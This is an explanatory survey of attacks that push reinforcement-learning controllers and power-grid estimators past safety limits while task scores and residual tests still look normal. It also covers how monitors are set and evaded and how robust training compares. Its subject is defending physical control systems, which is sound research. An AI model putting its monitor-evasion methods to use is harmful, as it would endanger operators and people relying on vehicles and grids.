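# Detecting Attacks That Cause Unsafe Behavior but Leave Task Performance Intact

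## Task scores, safety limits and how controllers are monitored

An automated controller repeatedly reads sensors and chooses actions, usually to perform a task within safety limits. A score-preserving attack makes the controller break those limits while its task performance stays the same or improves. Someone who checks only task performance therefore has no reason to suspect an attack.

A vehicle may be rewarded for speed but required to stay under a speed limit. Suppose its supervisor sees only how well it completes each trip, and an attacker alters its sensor readings so that it drives too fast. The vehicle arrives early, and the supervisor records a good result. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) study such vehicles in simulation in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*. They note that a late arrival looks abnormal but an early one may not,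 because it is hard to say how good is too good. People who run real systems usually set a lower limit on performance but no upper one.

### Reward and safety cost

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains controllers by trial and error. An *observation* is what the controller receives about its situation at one moment, such as its speed and its distance from the edge of the road. A *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. After every action the controller gets a *reward*, a number for how much that step helped with the task, and the total reward over a run is the task score. Research on safe reinforcement learning also gives each step a cost, a number that is above zero when the step breaks a safety limit. The running total of these costs is the *safety cost*.

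The usual cost rule for speed limits ignores how far the robot exceeds the limit. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated test tasks for robots, adds a fixed cost whenever the robot is over the limit. The velocity tasks in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) work the same way, adding one unit for every time step above the limit. A robot that spends 40 steps just over the limit therefore gets the same total cost as one that spends 40 steps at twice the limit. For some other limits in CRAX, such as a maximum height, the cost grows with the excess.

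Training then aims to solve a constrained problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} c_t\Big]\le \kappa$$

Here π is the policy, r and c are the reward and cost at step t, 𝔼 is the average over many runs, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most κ. Tomilin and colleagues call this the most widely adopted formulation in the field. Some stricter versions require a limit to hold at every step.

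A policy that meets the constraint can still break the speed limit. Tomilin and colleagues count a policy as safe if its cost per run, averaged over 128 test runs, stays below 25. If each step spent speeding adds one unit of cost, a robot can average 24 such steps per run and still count as safe. Liu, Guo and colleagues point out that the bound applies only to the average, so a single run may exceed it. A supervisor therefore can't tell from one run, with or without a violation, whether a policy is safe.

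Reward and safety tend to conflict. The vehicle earns more reward the faster it goes, and only the safety constraint keeps the policy from going faster. An attack that makes the vehicle violate the constraint therefore need not lower its task score, and in several of the simulations by Liu, Guo and colleagues the score rose.

Monitoring the cost directly is harder on a real machine, where someone has to measure it, than in a simulator, which reports it at every step. Liu, Guo and colleagues observe that velocity, acceleration and distance to the goal are easy to read from sensors, whereas safety signals are often sparse. A collision detector, for example, shows nothing until the collision. Speed is an easier case, since a speedometer that nobody has tampered with would show whether the machine was over the limit. Subtracting the cost from the reward to get a single number does not help much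 either, because a fast, unsafe run and a slow, safe one can have the same total.

### A power grid and its estimated state

Power engineers have studied a related problem in transmission grids since 2009. A transmission grid carries electricity from generators to consumers over a large area. Its *lines* carry power between junctions called *buses*, where generators and consumers also connect. Buses are usually inside fenced sites called substations. There are several routes through the network between any power plant and any customer. Meters at the substations measure voltages, the power that enters or leaves a bus, and the flow on individual lines. They send their readings to a control center, where operators watch the grid and can switch equipment remotely.

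A power grid also has a task, supplying customers, and safety limits. Kundur's *Cyber Security of the Smart Grid* gives the standard classification of operating states. In the *normal* state, the generators supply every customer and no limit is broken, including limits on maximum generation and on minimum and maximum voltage. In the *emergency* state, the grid still supplies every customer, but some limits are broken and operators must correct this. Disconnecting customers or equipment to stabilize the system leads to the *restorative* state. As with the speeding vehicle, a supervisor who measured only delivered power would see nothing wrong with a grid in the emergency state. A normal state is secure if the grid would stay normal after a critical outage, such as the loss of a line or a generator, and insecure if it would not. Operators have to calculate whether a normal state is secure from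 the condition of the whole grid, because no gauge at a substation shows it.

They cannot read that condition directly from the meters. According to Giri, in *Real Time Grid Management*, the control center collects readings every 2 to 4 seconds. The readings have no time stamps, arrive with varying delays and contain errors of unknown size, and some substations send no readings. A computer therefore performs *state estimation*. The state of the grid is the set of voltages at all its buses, which can be used with a model of the network to calculate the flow on every line. The computer looks for the state that best fits all the readings. There are normally more readings than unknowns, so it can check readings against each other and flag those that look wrong. The calculation typically runs every 10 to 30 seconds and gives what Giri calls a "best guess" for every substation, including those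 without meters.

Almost everything else in the control center depends on this estimate. Kundur compares the estimator to a filter between the raw readings and the programs that use them. One such program, contingency analysis, uses the estimated state to check which possible outages would cause trouble. If the estimated state is wrong, the results of that check are wrong too. A false reading can overload a line only if someone or something acts on it or fails to act. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) make this point about their own attacks in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*. Control-room staff usually take part in decisions, and experienced operators may notice that something is off. The vehicle acts on its observations without a person to check them.

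### What a monitor does

A *monitor* is any procedure for deciding, from observed signals, whether to raise an alarm. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues describe the common design for physical plants in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*. The monitor receives the sensor readings and the controller's commands, and uses a model of the plant to predict the next readings. It raises an alarm if the difference between the predicted and actual readings exceeds a *threshold*. For example, opening a valve should raise the water level in the tank, so if the reported level stays flat, the valve, the sensor or the controller has a problem. The vehicle's supervisor runs a much simpler monitor, with the task score as its signal and some minimum acceptable score as its threshold.

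A monitor can raise an alarm when nothing is wrong, which is a *false alarm*, or fail to raise one when something is, which is a *missed detection*. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed detections. Engineers commonly set the threshold by deciding what rate of false alarms they can accept, as *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) does. Normal operation provides plenty of data for estimating that rate, while data from attacks is scarce.

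The accepted false-alarm rate is easy to misread because the number of false alarms also depends on how often the test runs. If a test runs with every state estimate and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of its decisions, operators get between eight and nine false alarms a day with an estimate every 10 seconds, and about three with one every 30 seconds. Urbina and colleagues therefore prefer to state the expected time between false alarms. They also prefer it because real attacks are rare, so even a test with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms, and staff who keep finding nothing may stop investigating alarms.

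Even without an attacker, a silent alarm can mean either that nothing is wrong or that the alarm has failed. In August 2003, a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. An official investigation found that a control-room alarm at the utility FirstEnergy was not working, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The operators did not know that three high-voltage lines had gone out of service after touching trees, and took no action that might have contained the outage.

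### Random faults and chosen ones

Control systems have had automatic safety checks for decades: tests for bad data, protective relays and emergency shutdowns. Cárdenas and Daescu explain in *Evaluating the Security of Anomaly Detection in CPS* why these checks do not carry over to attacks. Designers built most of them for random faults or familiar failures, such as a sensor that freezes at one value. A random fault follows some probability distribution that does not depend on the detection threshold, so it makes sense to ask how likely the signal is to cross that threshold. An attacker, however, can choose false values that keep the signal below it, so the detection rate for random faults does not measure how well a check detects attacks.

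Some of the methods grid engineers already used could handle several interacting bad readings, not just single random errors. Liu, Ning and Reiter show that such methods can miss malicious readings, though they grant that the methods appear at first glance to cover them. The methods they examined, which use a simplified linear model of the grid, all assume that bad readings produce large gaps between what the meters report and what the estimated state implies. Someone who knows the grid's current configuration can choose false readings that don't produce large gaps.

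The water-treatment experiments of Urbina and colleagues show how an evaluation with a perfect detection rate can mislead. Their test plant doses water with acid, and a pH below 5 damages the filters and pipes. When the researchers falsified the pH readings, two different tests raised an alarm. They also made the acid pump ignore commands to switch off while reporting that it was off, and one of the two tests, which adds up small deviations over time, caught that as well. The same test easily caught several random attacks, so its detection rate on the attacks tried was 100%. Urbina and colleagues then considered an *adaptive attacker*, who knows the plant model, the test and the threshold, and adjusts the attack to stay undetected whenever the defender adjusts the threshold. The detection rate against that attacker is zero by definition, so it cannot be used to choose between two monitors.

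### What a normal signal is worth

The rest of the subject depends on how much a defender can still infer about safety from a signal S when the attacker must keep S looking normal.

In ordinary operation, a normal S is usually evidence of safety, because most things that endanger the system also disturb S. The attacker deliberately removes that connection. If S looks normal in every attack, then a normal S is at least as likely during an attack as outside one, so it is not evidence against an attack. Having to keep S normal may still limit the damage an attacker can do. Urbina and colleagues argue that an attacker who must stay hidden from a physics-based monitor has to imitate plausible plant behavior, which restricts what the attack can achieve. The value of monitoring S therefore depends on how much keeping it normal restricts the attacker. In the speeding vehicle example, keeping the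 task score normal does not restrict the attacker at all, because speeding improves the score.

Whether a monitor can detect an attack depends on what the attacker knows, what the attacker can alter, and what data reach the monitor. Teixeira and colleagues classify attacks in a similar way, separating advance knowledge of the system from the ability to read live data, and both of these from the ability to change data or disturb the equipment. A replay attack, which feeds the controller old recordings of its own sensors, requires the ability to record and replace readings but no model of the plant. What they call a covert attack requires full knowledge of the plant, the controller and the detector. In their setup, the detector sits beside the controller and receives only the readings that the controller gets and the commands that it sends. If someone falsifies the readings before they arrive,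 both receive the same false readings.

| Case | What the attacker knows | What the attacker can alter | What reaches the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle of Liu, Guo and colleagues | The trained policy | The controller's observations, within a small range; never the vehicle's true position or speed directly | The task score |
| Grid of Liu, Ning and Reiter | The grid's current configuration | The readings of some meters | All readings as they arrive at the control center |
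| Water plant of Urbina and colleagues | The plant model, the test and its threshold | A sensor or an actuator, such as a pump | Readings as received, and commands as sent |

Defenders have some influence over each of these. A grid's configuration changes often through maintenance and unexpected outages, and Liu, Ning and Reiter consider both the difficulty of tracking these changes and the physical protection around many meters to be real obstacles for attackers. The monitor can also get a reading by a route that the attacker does not control. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues show in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* that a monitor that only processes the data it receives can be ineffective against an attacker who has a model of the system and access to some of its inputs and outputs.

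## Attacks that keep the task score and break the safety limit

In their 2022 study of simulated robots, Liu and colleagues argue that controllers can commonly earn more reward by breaking a safety limit, as a vehicle might by speeding. Wherever a safety limit keeps reward down, an attack that raises the reward far enough must also break the limit. Their proof covers the best possible safe controller, and their experiments with trained controllers gave more mixed results.

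### Why a high enough score implies a violation

Liu and colleagues judge an attack on a controller's observations by two differences:

$$J_E = V_c^{\text{attacked}} - V_c^{\text{normal}},\qquad J_S = V_r^{\text{attacked}} - V_r^{\text{normal}}$$

Here V_c is the expected total cost of a run and V_r is the expected total reward, for the same policy with and without the attack. J_E is the attack's *effectiveness*, the rise in cost. J_S is its *reward stealthiness*, and an attack counts as stealthy if J_S is zero or positive, meaning the reward does not fall. A score-preserving attack is both effective and stealthy. Stealth here concerns only the task score, whereas ε-stealthiness in control theory requires that no detector can tell the attack from normal operation by more than a small margin.

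The safe optimum is the highest expected reward a policy can achieve while keeping its expected cost within the limit κ. A *tempting policy* is any policy whose expected reward is higher than the safe optimum. Every tempting policy breaks the limit, because no policy within the limit can exceed the safe optimum.

This is almost true by definition, but it assumes that tempting policies exist, and sometimes they don't. For example, if the fastest way to drive a route stays within the speed limit, training for reward alone will find a safe policy. Whether tempting policies exist also depends on the limit κ, because every policy is safe if κ is high enough. Liu and colleagues consider only problems with at least one tempting policy, reasoning that the others do not need safe reinforcement learning.

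In such problems, the best safe policy has an expected cost exactly at the limit, κ. Suppose κ is 5, the proposed best safe policy has an expected cost of 3, and a tempting policy has an expected cost of 15. If the controller chooses at random before each run, following the tempting policy with probability 1/6 and the proposed policy otherwise, the expected cost is 15/6 + (5 × 3)/6 = 5, which the limit allows. The expected reward is higher because the tempting policy earns more, so the proposed policy was not the best. The proof requires controllers that can randomize in this way, though Liu and colleagues say that in most environments some policy lies exactly on the limit anyway. Because an optimal policy is already at the limit, any attack that adds to its expected cost takes it over.

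The main proposition is that an attacker who maximizes the reward against an optimal policy is guaranteed to be both stealthy and effective if the permitted falsification is large enough to push the expected reward above the safe optimum. Above that level, the controller is in effect following a tempting policy, and all tempting policies are unsafe.

The proposition does not apply if the reward never exceeds the safe optimum, which may happen when the attacker can change the observations only slightly. The proposition also concerns optimal policies, while training usually produces slightly worse ones. If the safe optimum is 560 and a trained policy earns 500, an attack could raise its reward to 550 without breaking the safety limit.

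### What happened to trained controllers

Liu and colleagues trained three simulated robots (a car, a drone and a legged "ant") on two tasks. In the Run task, a robot earns reward for running fast between two boundaries and incurs cost if it crosses a boundary or exceeds its speed limit. In the Circle task, it earns reward for moving around a circle but must stay inside a zone narrower than the circle. The training algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian, penalizes cost and adjusts the size of the penalty during training. The cost limit was 5. For each robot and task, they trained policies with 5 random seeds and ran each policy for 50 episodes. The attacker could change each number in the observation by at most 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and ant.

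The following results are for policies without special protection, under the attack that maximizes reward. The "shift" is the change in average reward divided by the normal standard deviation.

| Robot and task | Normal reward | Reward under attack | Shift | Normal cost | Cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 560.86 ± 1.09 | 625.12 | +59 | 0.16 | 184.08 |
| Drone-Run | 346.10 ± 2.71 | 359.01 | +4.8 | 0.00 | 78.82 |
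| Ant-Run | 703.11 ± 3.83 | 714.37 | +2.9 | 1.30 | 120.68 |
| Car-Circle | 446.83 ± 9.89 | 296.17 | −15 | 1.32 | 89.23 |
| Drone-Circle | 706.94 ± 53.66 | 121.85 | −11 | 4.55 | 20.01 |
| Ant-Circle | 186.71 ± 28.65 | 232.42 | +1.6 | 4.47 | 80.59 |

The cost went far above the limit in all six cases. A Car-Run episode lasts 200 steps, so a cost of 184 is nearly one unit per step, and the car was in violation for much of the run while its reward rose by 11%. The attack was score-preserving in four cases. In the other two, the car's reward on the Circle task fell by a third and the drone's by more than four fifths. The proposition did not apply to these two cases because the reward did not exceed the safe optimum, but the cost still rose.

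The cost-boundary result does not explain these failures well. Four of the six policies normally had a cost between 0 and 1.3, well under their allowance of 5, so they were not at the limit in the sense of the proof. The explanation is more likely physical. A car can drive just under the speed limit and incur no cost, but a small error in its observations is then enough to take it over the limit.

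Liu and colleagues also tried an attack that maximizes cost directly. By definition, a perfect version of this attack would cause at least as high a cost as any other attack of the same size. But the version they tested caused clearly lower costs than the reward-maximizing attack in three of the six cases (65.56 versus 120.68 on Ant-Run). It must therefore have fallen short of the maximum, so the costs in the table are best read as lower limits on what a stronger attacker could cause.

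Older attacks on reinforcement learning aim to lower the reward, and some of them do almost nothing to make the controller unsafe. One attack makes the controller's actions differ as much as possible from its normal ones. On Car-Run, it cut the reward to 500.72 and left the safety cost at 0.04. Another attack, which minimizes reward, cut it to 496.65 with zero cost. Liu and colleagues suggest that the loss of reward may keep a robot away from risky situations, which fits Car-Run because a slower car is less likely to speed. The action-changing attack did make the drones unsafe. It raised their cost to 48.3 on the Run task, with hardly any change in reward, and to 42.04 on the Circle task, where the reward fell steeply.

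Random sensor noise can cause the same problem without an attacker. When Liu and colleagues added random errors of the same size to the drone's observations, its reward on the Run task was 346.67, compared with 346.10 normally, but its safety cost rose from zero to 20.53. A supervisor watching only the reward would have missed the noisy sensor.

### What an alarm on the score would have caught

Based on the averages in the table, an alarm that goes off when the reward falls more than three standard deviations below normal would catch the attacks on Car-Circle and Drone-Circle and miss the other four. On Car-Run, it would go off for the two older attacks, which cause almost no violations, but not for the attack with a cost of 184.

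Liu and colleagues define stealth in terms of this kind of one-sided alarm. They acknowledge that a two-sided definition, which also counts a rise in reward as suspicious, would be stricter, and they expect that an attack meeting it would be harder to find. In their results, the Car-Run reward under attack was 59 standard deviations above normal, so any upper threshold set from normal data would have caught it. An upper threshold at three standard deviations would also have caught the attack on Drone-Run, but it would have narrowly missed the one on Ant-Run and missed the one on Ant-Circle by a wide margin.

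Some attacks in the study would have passed both thresholds, although nobody designed them to. The cost-maximizing attack on Ant-Circle raised the cost to 67.43 but left the average reward at 185.89, against a normal 186.71. That difference in reward is smaller than the sampling error, so even averaging the reward over every run in the experiment would not reveal the attack. The training algorithm also matters. A car trained with CVPO, a different safe-learning method, earned 530.04 ± 1.61 normally and 533.52 under the reward-maximizing attack, a rise of only about two standard deviations. Its cost rose from almost nothing to 14.42, nearly three times the limit.

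A rise in reward is also harder to notice when normal runs vary more. In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) repeated the cost-maximizing attack on a car in the Run task, with 10 seeds. The reward rose from 813.63 to 881.62 and the cost from 0 to 282. The 8% rise in reward is close to the 11% in the earlier study, but it amounts to only about two standard deviations, because the normal standard deviation was 34.47. On a real road, with traffic and weather, scores would presumably vary even more. A supervisor can compensate by averaging over ten independent runs, which reduces the random variation by a factor of about three and turns a shift of two standard deviations into one of about six, but by then the car has completed ten unsafe runs.

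The result on tempting policies suggests setting the upper threshold at the safe optimum rather than at an "unusually high" reward. Any policy whose expected reward is above the safe optimum is unsafe, so an alarm set there would never flag a safe policy, as long as the supervisor averages over enough runs, the task has not become easier, and the reward figures are genuine. But nobody knows the safe optimum of a realistic task, and a trained safe policy gives only a lower limit on it. If the supervisor instead sets the threshold at the policy's own normal score, some alarms will come from improvements that don't break the safety limit.

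An attacker who knows both thresholds can settle for a smaller rise. Liu and colleagues left two-sided stealth, where the score must stay within a band, for future research. None of their attacks had to meet that condition, so they don't show how much harm would still be possible under it, though the Ant-Circle figures suggest it can be a lot. The supervisor also has an advantage in their simulations, because the reward comes from the robot's true motion. A supervisor who calculates the score from the falsified speed readings has less reliable information, which is one reason to measure safety separately.

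### Scores that already include safety

Two studies of learned grid controllers found large drops in reward under attack. In *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) falsified the measurements sent to a controller that switches lines and reconfigures a simulated grid. The controller's average reward fell from 202.38 to 42.14, a drop of over 75%, and the grid ran for an average of about 5 steps instead of 18.

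Part of the explanation is that the reward in this task depends on how much spare capacity the lines have, with a large penalty for cascading failures, in which one overload leads to the next. An attack that harms the grid therefore also lowers the score. Another part is that Chen and colleagues chose falsifications that distorted the controller's actions and did not try to keep the reward up. Their result therefore does not rule out a score-preserving attack on a grid controller.

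The 75% drop would also have been hard to notice in a single run. The normal standard deviation was 180.94, larger than the drop itself, so a run with a reward of 42 is not unusual. The attack is detectable only in the average over many runs. The drop was much clearer on a second task, keeping voltages within limits on a standard 39-bus test grid. One controller's reward fell from −2.91 ± 1.1 to −15.44, about eleven standard deviations.

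Chen and colleagues also targeted one line in a small six-bus grid. They changed the measurements by no more than 5%, which made the controller charge a battery at peak demand and overloaded the line for more than 8 hours out of 24. For this attack, they reported how close the line came to its limit but not the reward. This is the most interesting case for a monitor because an overload on one line could have little effect on a score that covers the whole grid.

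*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks on controllers that had won an international competition in running simulated grids. The attacker tried to minimize the reward by disconnecting power lines, without altering the measurements. The controllers lost over 90% of their performance.

The reward in that study is zero in a blackout and otherwise depends on operating costs, namely the energy lost in the lines and the cost of changing generator output. A score like this reflects a blackout but not the loss of safety margin beforehand, so a grid one line failure away from collapse can earn as much as a secure one. Chen and colleagues' reward is better in this respect because it counts spare line capacity. Including safety in the score helps a monitor only as far as the score measures the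 limit under attack.

### Attackers with less information

Liu and colleagues' attacks assume access to the trained policy, and the two strongest also assume access to estimates of its future reward and cost. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that keeping these secret gives limited protection. Twenty recordings of a controller behaving safely, plus a practice environment for the same task, were enough to mount an attack. When the recordings came from a different safe controller instead of the target, the resulting cost was about the same, with a median ratio of 1.03 over 11 pairs of controllers. Publishing driving data from one safe vehicle may therefore help people attack another.

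Their driving-simulator results are the closest this literature comes to an attack that a two-sided alarm would miss. The average reward was 256.5 normally and 254.7, 255.8 and 246.7 under attacks of three sizes. The largest attack made the vehicle speed, raising the cost from 0.01 to 11.93 while changing the reward by less than 4%.

The attack on the drone in the Run task, however, was not stealthy by the 2022 definition, because it reduced the reward from the normal 1137 to between 829 and 964. Lost reward was again a poor guide to harm, and ranking the attacks by it would put the worst one last. The smallest attack gave a reward of 829 and a cost of 8.68, while the largest gave a reward of 964 and a cost of 256.14.

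Fan and colleagues also ran into a problem measuring cost on the Circle task. Larger attacks on the drone raised the share of runs that ended early from 4% to 94%. Shorter runs have less time to accumulate cost, so the total per run fell even though violations per step nearly tripled, from 0.092 to 0.264. A supervisor with a reliable safety signal should divide it by the length of the run and record early endings separately.

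The attack was repeated on a small physical robot driving around an indoor track. It altered the output of the robot's vision system and did not try to fool the camera. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 test drives. It stayed on the track in all 5 drives with random errors of the same size, and in all 20 drives with no attack.

### Training controllers to withstand attacks

Because the score may not reveal an attack, another option is to train a controller that small falsifications hardly affect. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) divides the training methods into two families. Regularization-based methods add a penalty to the training objective, typically for choosing different actions when the observation changes slightly. Attack-driven methods, usually called adversarial training, train the policy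 while it is under attack.

There is a mathematical reason to expect the penalty to help. Liu and colleagues prove a limit on the expected cost of a safe policy under attack:

$$V_c^{\text{attacked}} \le \kappa + 2xC\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{4\gamma x}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\left(p+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

Here x is the largest change that the permitted falsification can make to the policy's action probabilities, C is the largest cost of a single step, and p is the highest chance of entering an unsafe state in one step. As x shrinks to zero, the right-hand side shrinks to κ. A policy that reacts less to small changes is therefore safer in the worst case.

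The inequality is a very weak guarantee, though. With C = 1 and the experiments' γ = 0.995, the total discounted cost can never exceed 200 in any case. The right-hand side drops below 200 only if x is less than about 0.0012, which means that no falsification may shift the action probabilities by more than roughly a tenth of a percentage point. The inequality gives a direction for training, but it does not certify any realistic controller.

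Andam and colleagues derive similar bounds for reward. They show that the gap between normal and worst-case reward is at most an existing training penalty plus a term for how much the attack changes the policy. This explains why adding this kind of penalty to other methods makes them more robust, which had previously been shown only empirically. But the guarantee covers only reward. An attack that preserves the score leaves no reward gap, so a policy can satisfy the guarantee perfectly while the attacker makes it violate every safety limit.

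*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) points out that the worst disturbance for the reward and the worst for the safety constraint may differ, so training against a single adversary whose objective mixes the two may fail. In the Car-Run experiments, an extreme example, the attack that minimized reward produced no violations, so a policy trained only against it would never have practiced under an attack that causes them.

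The 2022 and 2026 studies disagree about which family works better in practice. Liu and colleagues found that adversarial training against their own two attacks produced the safest policies. Policies trained with a regularization penalty kept their reward but were often unsafe under attack. Fan and colleagues used their own method to attack the trained models that Liu and colleagues had released, and found nearly the reverse. The average costs for the car on the Circle task were as follows:

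| Training method | 2022, cost-maximizing attack | 2022, reward-maximizing attack | 2026 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robust training | 38.56 | 89.23 | 96.8 |
| Adversarial, against the cost-maximizing attack | 1.44 | 8.99 | 65.1 |
| Adversarial, against the reward-maximizing attack | 2.21 | 1.66 | 66.6 |
| Regularization, original form | 126.3 | 94.19 | 56.1 |
| Regularization, with the cost-maximizing attack | 91.07 | 87.62 | 0.8 |
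| Regularization, with the reward-maximizing attack | 99.3 | 83.89 | 31.3 |

In 2026, adversarial training seemed to raise the safety cost on the drone's Run task, from 65.6 without any robust training to 108.2 and 210.3 with the two adversarial versions.

The studies tested attacks of different sizes. Liu and colleagues tested each policy at its training size, 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone. The 2026 figures are for a size of 0.10, twice the car's training size and four times the drone's. A policy trained only against small falsifications may well fail against larger ones. Fan and colleagues also ran tests at 0.05, but their table of defenses gives only the results at 0.10, so it does not isolate the effect of size.

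The kind of attack also changed. In 2022 the adversarially trained policies faced the two attacks used in their training. Xu and colleagues provide evidence that the choice of attack matters. In one of their tasks, where a ball-shaped robot moves in a circle, two defenses each worked best against the attack they were designed for. Without robust training, the robot's cost was about 76 under the cost-maximizing attack and about 75 under a new attack that builds up over successive steps. Adversarial training against the first attack reduced these costs to 8.58 and 25.32. The researchers' own method, designed with the new attack in mind, reduced them to 15.56 and 3.84.

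Neither difference explains the most striking result in the table, which is that the cost of the policy regularized with the cost-maximizing attack fell from 91 in 2022 to 0.8 in 2026, under a larger falsification. Fan and colleagues tested only one trained model per method, while the 2022 figure averages five, so their model may have been unusually good. The policy may also resist their attack but remain weak against the earlier ones. They report a cost of 7.5 when the attacker can see inside the policy, which is still low, but they do not report how it did against the 2022 attacks. Until someone runs both sets of attacks on the same models at the same size, it is safest to assume that neither ranking is general.

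Liu and colleagues show that, in theory, a policy trained to stay within its cost limit under the true cost-maximizing attack is safe under every attack of the same size. But the version of that attack they used in practice was not the true maximum, and an attacker can exceed the size used in training. Some adversarially trained policies exceeded the cost limit of 5 even in the paper's tests. On the Run task, the drone trained against the cost-maximizing attack reached a cost of 13.48 under the reward-maximizing attack.

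Robust training also lowers reward. The car's normal reward on the Circle task was 447 without robust training and 270 after adversarial training against the cost-maximizing attack. The regularized drone that had zero cost in the 2026 test earned 553 on the Run task, against 1137 for the unprotected drone, so some of its safety may come from doing the task less vigorously. Other regularized policies never learned to do the task at all. Liu and colleagues say this happens with the reward-maximizing attack because the penalty forces the policy to act in high-reward situations as it would in lower-reward ones, which discourages it from seeking reward.

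The strength of the attacks used in training also matters. According to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), attacks that are too strong can make the task unsolvable and destroy the learning signal, while weak ones produce little robustness. Liu and colleagues addressed this by gradually increasing the attack size. Pan and colleagues got good results only when they started with a grid controller that could already do the job. Further training then improved its performance both with and without attacks. Adversarial training also typically takes a great deal of computing power, according to a survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

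A simpler protection is to leave more room below the limit. On the Run task, Fan and colleagues tested cars trained with another safe-learning method, FOCOPS. These cars happened to drive more slowly and scored between 721 and 794, compared with 853 for the standard policy. They had no violations under attacks up to a size of 0.10, and at 0.20 their cost was between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the standard policy. This margin does not guarantee safety. In the 2022 study, FOCOPS cars that were also slower than the standard ones still reached a cost of about 25 at a size of 0.05, compared with 184 for the standard policy.

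This kind of margin also makes an alarm on high scores more useful. One of Liu and colleagues' adversarially trained cars normally earned a reward of 505.76 ± 9.11 on the Run task. The cost-maximizing attack raised its reward to 552.98, about five standard deviations above normal, while its cost stayed at zero. The attack had used up the car's safety margin without breaking the limit. A supervisor with an upper threshold on reward would have had a warning before the first violation.

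## What a residual test can and cannot detect

A monitor can check the sensor readings against each other instead of watching the task score. Control centers do this when they estimate the state of a power grid.

### The estimate and its residual

In the 1960s, power engineers tried to calculate the voltages at important buses directly from meter readings, which local staff collected and phoned in to a control center. According to *PSSE Redux* (Kekatos, Wang and colleagues, 2017), the equations never had an exact solution because of errors in the timing, the meters and the grid model. State estimation handles this by allowing for an error in every reading.

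The simplest version uses a linear model:

$$z = Hx + e$$

Here z is the list of m readings, x is the list of n unknown state variables, and e is the list of unknown measurement errors. H is an m-by-n matrix that gives the effect of each state variable on each reading. It depends on which lines connect which buses and on the electrical properties of those lines. Power engineers call this the DC model. Its state variables are usually voltage angles, which describe how far the alternating voltage at one bus is ahead of or behind the voltage at another. Differences in angle drive power along the lines.

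The computer chooses the estimate x̂ that minimizes the sum of squared errors, with each error divided by σ, the standard deviation of that meter's normal error. An accurate meter therefore counts for more than a poor one. The solution is

$$\hat{x} = (H^{T}WH)^{-1}H^{T}Wz$$

where W is a diagonal matrix with the value 1/σ² for each meter. The *residual* is r = z − Hx̂, the gap between the readings received and the readings that the estimated state would produce. The test statistic is the sum that the estimate minimized:

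$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{r_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

If the meter errors are independent and normally distributed, J follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom. Engineers choose a false-alarm rate, commonly 5%, and set the threshold so that J exceeds it at that rate when all the meters work properly. Comparing J with this threshold is the *residual test*, which power engineers call bad data detection.

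The average value of J is m − n. The 300-bus test system, a standard simulated grid, has 1,122 readings and 300 state variables in the experiments of Liu, Ning and Reiter, so J averages 822 and the 5% threshold is about 890. A single reading that is wrong by five standard deviations raises the average by at most 25, while J normally varies by about 40 either way, so the test can easily miss one bad meter in a large grid.

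Many control centers therefore use the *largest-normalized-residual test*, which divides each reading's residual by that residual's normal standard deviation and compares the largest result with a threshold. If it exceeds the threshold, the computer removes that reading and estimates the state again, repeating this until no result exceeds the threshold. The computer can also correct the reading by subtracting its estimated error (*Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems*, 2020).

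A residual test works well on ordinary faults. Kekatos and colleagues simulated a 14-bus grid 1,000 times with three measurements 20% too large. The average error of the estimated state was 0.143 without any test and 0.041 with the largest-normalized-residual test. An ideal estimator that excluded exactly the bad readings had an error of 0.037. When there were no bad readings, the test raised the error slightly, from 0.0278 to 0.0286, presumably because it sometimes threw out good ones.

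### Two meters that agree

Suppose two meters measure the same power flow, each with a normal error of 0.1, and the true value is 10. Two readings and one unknown leave one degree of freedom, for which the standard table *Critical Values for Chi-Square* gives a 5% threshold of 3.84.

| First meter | Second meter | Estimate | Statistic J | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.1 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 2 | No |
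| 10.1 | 12.9 (3 too high) | 11.5 | 392 | Yes |
| 13.1 (3 too high) | 9.9 | 11.5 | 512 | Yes |
| 13.1 (3 too high) | 12.9 (3 too high) | 13.0 | 2 | No |

In the first row, the estimate is the average of the two readings. Each reading is one standard deviation from it, so J is 1 + 1 = 2. In the second row, each reading is 14 standard deviations from the average, so J is 196 + 196 = 392. In the last row, the readings are as close to each other as in the first, so J is 2 again, although the estimate is wrong by 3. The test checks whether the readings agree, so it cannot detect false readings that are this close to each other.

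The test limits an attacker who can falsify only one meter. If both meters are otherwise exact, the false reading can be off by about 0.28 before J reaches the threshold, which moves the estimate by 0.14, hardly more than a normal meter error.

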